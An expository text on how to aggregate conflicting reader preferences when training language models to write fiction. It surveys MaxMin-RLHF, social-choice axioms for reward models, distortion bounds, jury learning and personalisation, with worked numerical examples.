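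The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for choosing the option with the highest average in 1955, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises it. Suppose each reader's preferences between gambles, and the group's, are consistent enough to represent with numbers. Suppose also that the group treats all readers alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every reader is. Then the group must rank options by the sum of the readers' numbers, which gives the same ranking as their average.

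Majority voting needs no such numbers, but it ignores how strongly people feel and sometimes produces no winner. If a third of readers rank the stories A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### Writing for the least satisfied group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that aims to improve results for the least satisfied group of raters. To form the groups, the method assigns each rater to the one of several reward models that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeats. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group whose reward model gives the writing model's current output the lowest average score, and trains the writing model to raise that score.

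This method can do better than always writing C, because a writing model can vary its output. If it wrote C 42% of the time and A and B 29% of the time each, every group's average enjoyment would be about 0.42. Always writing C gives the least satisfied group only 0.3, and the average overall is 0.37.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a pooled model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences. If rewards are weighted sums of a text's features, the shortfall is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the raters. In their experiments, which used GPT-4 as the raters, a pooled reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when two groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times as large, the figure fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

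The evidence that their method fixes this is weaker. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, for three pairs of groups. The table gives the average share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |
| Pooled, groups of equal size | 55% | 53% |
| Pooled, first group ten times as large | 55% | 45% |

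MaxMin-RLHF seems to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The differences in that row could easily be due to chance.

The rule can also give a very small group a lot of influence. If 1% of readers dislike everything the writing model produces, training will focus on them, even if they gain very little and everyone else loses a great deal.

### Scores from different people have no common scale

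To find the least satisfied group, a developer has to compare one group's scores with another's. Scores learned from choices can't be compared this way because they have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score for A's fans wouldn't change any predictions of what they choose, but it would make them look very satisfied, and the developer would stop training the writing model to please them.

Adding a constant to all of one reader's scores doesn't affect which text has the highest average, but the size of the differences between the scores does. A reader who chooses one text over another 90% of the time gives it a lead of 2.2 points, while one who chooses it 60% of the time gives it a lead of 0.4. The first reader therefore counts more than five times as much in the average. That reader may care more about the difference, or may just be more careful. The developer can treat the scores as strength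 of feeling only by assuming that all readers are equally careful.

Another option is to rescale each reader's scores to run from 0 for their least favourite text to 1 for their favourite. This assumes that every reader has the same amount to gain, so someone who finds all three stories nearly equal would count as much as someone who loves one and hates the rest. The result also depends on which stories are included, since adding a very bad one would raise each reader's scores for all the others except their favourite.

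Gambles can measure how strongly one reader prefers some texts to others. If a reader who likes A best and B least is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B, then C is worth 0.3 to that reader on a scale where B is 0 and A is 1. Comparing that scale with another reader's still requires an assumption.

Developers also need more than one comparison from each person, because a rule that protects the least satisfied readers must distinguish a group that is indifferent between two texts from a group that is split between them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe proofs that one comparison per person can't make this distinction, while two per person can reveal the mix of tastes under mild conditions. This is more hopeful than the result by Qin and colleagues discussed earlier,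 probably because these proofs assume that each reader's taste is a weighted sum of known features.

### When every reader prefers the text that loses

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, tests whether a rule always meets certain basic conditions. One condition, unanimity, requires X to rank above Y if every reader prefers X to Y. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that reward models can violate this condition.

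Suppose a reward model scores a story by a weighted sum of its humour and suspense. Sixty percent of readers give humour a weight of 1 and suspense a weight of −0.9, and the other 40% swap these weights. If story X has one more unit of both than story Y, every reader prefers X by 0.1. But suppose nearly all the training pairs differ only by four units of humour or only by one unit of suspense. Readers choose the funnier story 60% of the time, so four units of humour raise the model's score by ln(60/40), or 0.41, and one unit raises it by 0.10. They also choose the less suspenseful story 60% of the time, so one unit of suspense lowers the score by 0.41. The reward model therefore scores X about 0.3 points below Y.

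The theorem applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar ones if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. A model that could score every text independently would never fail this way, but it also couldn't score a text that no rater had seen. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in more flexible models.

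Ge and colleagues also showed that these losses can fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. Training on majority labels solves that problem, but no rule that uses only majorities and weighted sums can guarantee that the ranking follows every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues designed a more complicated rule that satisfies both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violates these conditions less often than standard training on both real and artificial data.

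### How far pooled training can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average enjoyment a developer can lose by learning only from choices. They define distortion as the highest achievable average divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that enjoyment lies between 0 and 1 and that each reader chooses between texts x and y by a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

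P(reader prefers x to y) = sigmoid(β × (enjoyment of x − enjoyment of y))

Here β measures how reliably readers choose what they enjoy more, and it is the same for everyone. If each reader makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited readers. Pooled training without a penalty for drifting from the original model can do worse, but its distortion never exceeds the square of this number.

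| β | Chance of choosing a text enjoyed at 1 over one enjoyed at 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

The guarantee gets worse as readers choose more reliably, because a reader who always picks the text they enjoy more, even if only slightly, reveals nothing about how much more they enjoy it.

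The proof uses a case that could easily arise with fiction. Suppose 11% of readers love one experimental story (enjoyment of 1) and get nothing from several conventional ones. The other 89% slightly enjoy the conventional stories (0.05) and get nothing from the experimental one. With β at 5, the experimental story wins about half of its comparisons, because its fans choose it almost every time and everyone else chooses nearly at random. All the stories therefore do about equally well in the votes, although the experimental one gives readers about 2.5 times as much enjoyment on average.

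A method called Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. It trains the writing model so that, on average, readers would not prefer any rival model's output. This doesn't guarantee the highest average. In the three-story example, a model trained this way would always write C, because C beats each of the others.

When pooled training includes a penalty for drift, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced this to a mismatch between the texts raters compare and the texts the writing model tends to produce. When the two match and the developer caps extreme scores, pooled training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This is a good reason to collect preference pairs from the writing model's own drafts, even though raters disagree most about those.

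### Appointing a jury or an editor

A developer can also decide openly whose taste counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for judging whether online comments are toxic. Its model predicts how each of 17,280 raters would score a comment. The person running the system assigns the seats on a jury, usually twelve, to groups or to named raters. The system fills the seats at random many times, averages each jury's predicted scores, and reports the median jury's result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

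The same method could choose between stories. A jury with four fans of each story would pick C, which would average 0.53 while the other two averaged 0.33, but a jury with eight fans of A and four of B would pick A. A publisher could also reserve jury seats by genre, so that horror readers have more say over horror.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The juries had a far larger share of non-white and non-binary members than the raters as a whole, and they changed 14% of the decisions. So the choice of jurors matters, but the figure doesn't show that the new decisions were better, and the study didn't test writing.

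With a single appointed editor, nobody has to compare scores between people. Other raters also have no reason to misreport their preferences, since their labels don't count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to misreport, and its main example is letting one randomly chosen person decide. In the three-story example, that would give an average enjoyment of 0.44, almost as high as the best single story. But a magazine that changed editors at random for every story would have no consistent style.

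### A different text for each reader

Printing a separate novel for every reader would be far too expensive, but a language model can write a new version of a story at little cost. If readers' tastes conflict, no single text can please them as well as separate versions can. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case: if half of readers enjoy only one text and half only another, giving everyone the same one of these texts yields an average enjoyment of 0.5, and giving each reader the text they enjoy yields 1.

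They also developed a method that uses one comparison per person to learn what to give each of several overlapping groups. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the best fixed choice was 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning provided, but only 1.08 times as good as what their method provided.

Ueda and Takayanagi (2025), in *PREFINE*, had a language model infer each reader's taste from a few past ratings and comments, write three to five criteria for that reader, and revise a story to meet them. Fourteen graduate students each ranked four sets of three short film synopses. The personalised revisions ranked best, with an average of 1.35, followed by synopses revised for general quality at 1.98. Synopses written with the reader's history in the prompt, but never revised, came last at 2.67. No student ranked a synopsis tailored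 to someone else, so the results don't show whether the personalised revisions did better because they suited that reader or because their criteria would have improved the story for anyone.

The most practical objection is that a developer knows little about a new reader. Zollo and colleagues argue that it is impractical to gather enough data to model every user separately, so systems will have to use data from similar users. How accurate these systems need to be depends on how much tastes conflict. In the three-story example, suppose a system sometimes picks a reader's favourite and otherwise gives them one of the other two at random. It beats the best single story if it picks the favourite more than 36% of the time, while random guessing would pick it 33% of the time. If readers enjoyed their second choice almost as much as their first, a system that often guessed wrong would do worse than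 a popular compromise.

A second objection is that personalised texts cater only to the taste a reader already has. Someone who has only ever chosen fast thrillers will get more of them, and the reward model will never have the data to show that they would have loved a slow family saga. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and they mention proposals to limit it. For fiction, a developer could write some of a reader's stories for other tastes and see which ones the reader finishes. The reader would enjoy some stories less at first, but might discover something new.

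Personal texts also make it harder for people to recommend books, argue about endings and quote lines to one another, because everyone has read a different story. Scores from solitary reading don't measure this loss. Offering a few versions avoids much of it. In the example, a choice between A and B gives 90% of readers their favourite, and each story still has a large audience. Every choice also gives the developer a new label, as in *Rushes*, where players chose how a story continued. But readers have to sample several texts before they can choose, which is easier with poems than with novels.

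### Which rule suits which kind of writing

When one person requests a bedtime story or other fiction, that reader's taste should decide. No one else has to like the result, so there is no need to average different readers' preferences. Until the developer has enough of that reader's choices to learn their taste, offering a few varied drafts is safer than guessing.

A publication with a house style should have an editor, or a small jury if the editor's blind spots are a problem. Readers choose it partly for its consistent taste, and those who dislike that taste can read something else. If it publishes several stories in each issue, it can print both A and B instead of compromising on C.

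A public notice has to work for readers who have no other text to choose. If a town tells residents to boil their tap water, how well the notice is understood by the group that understands it least matters more than how much the average reader enjoys it. Comparing scores between groups is also much easier, because the town can test what share of each group knows what to do after reading the notice. If the lowest-scoring group can't read the language, the town needs to translate the notice, because rewording it won't help.
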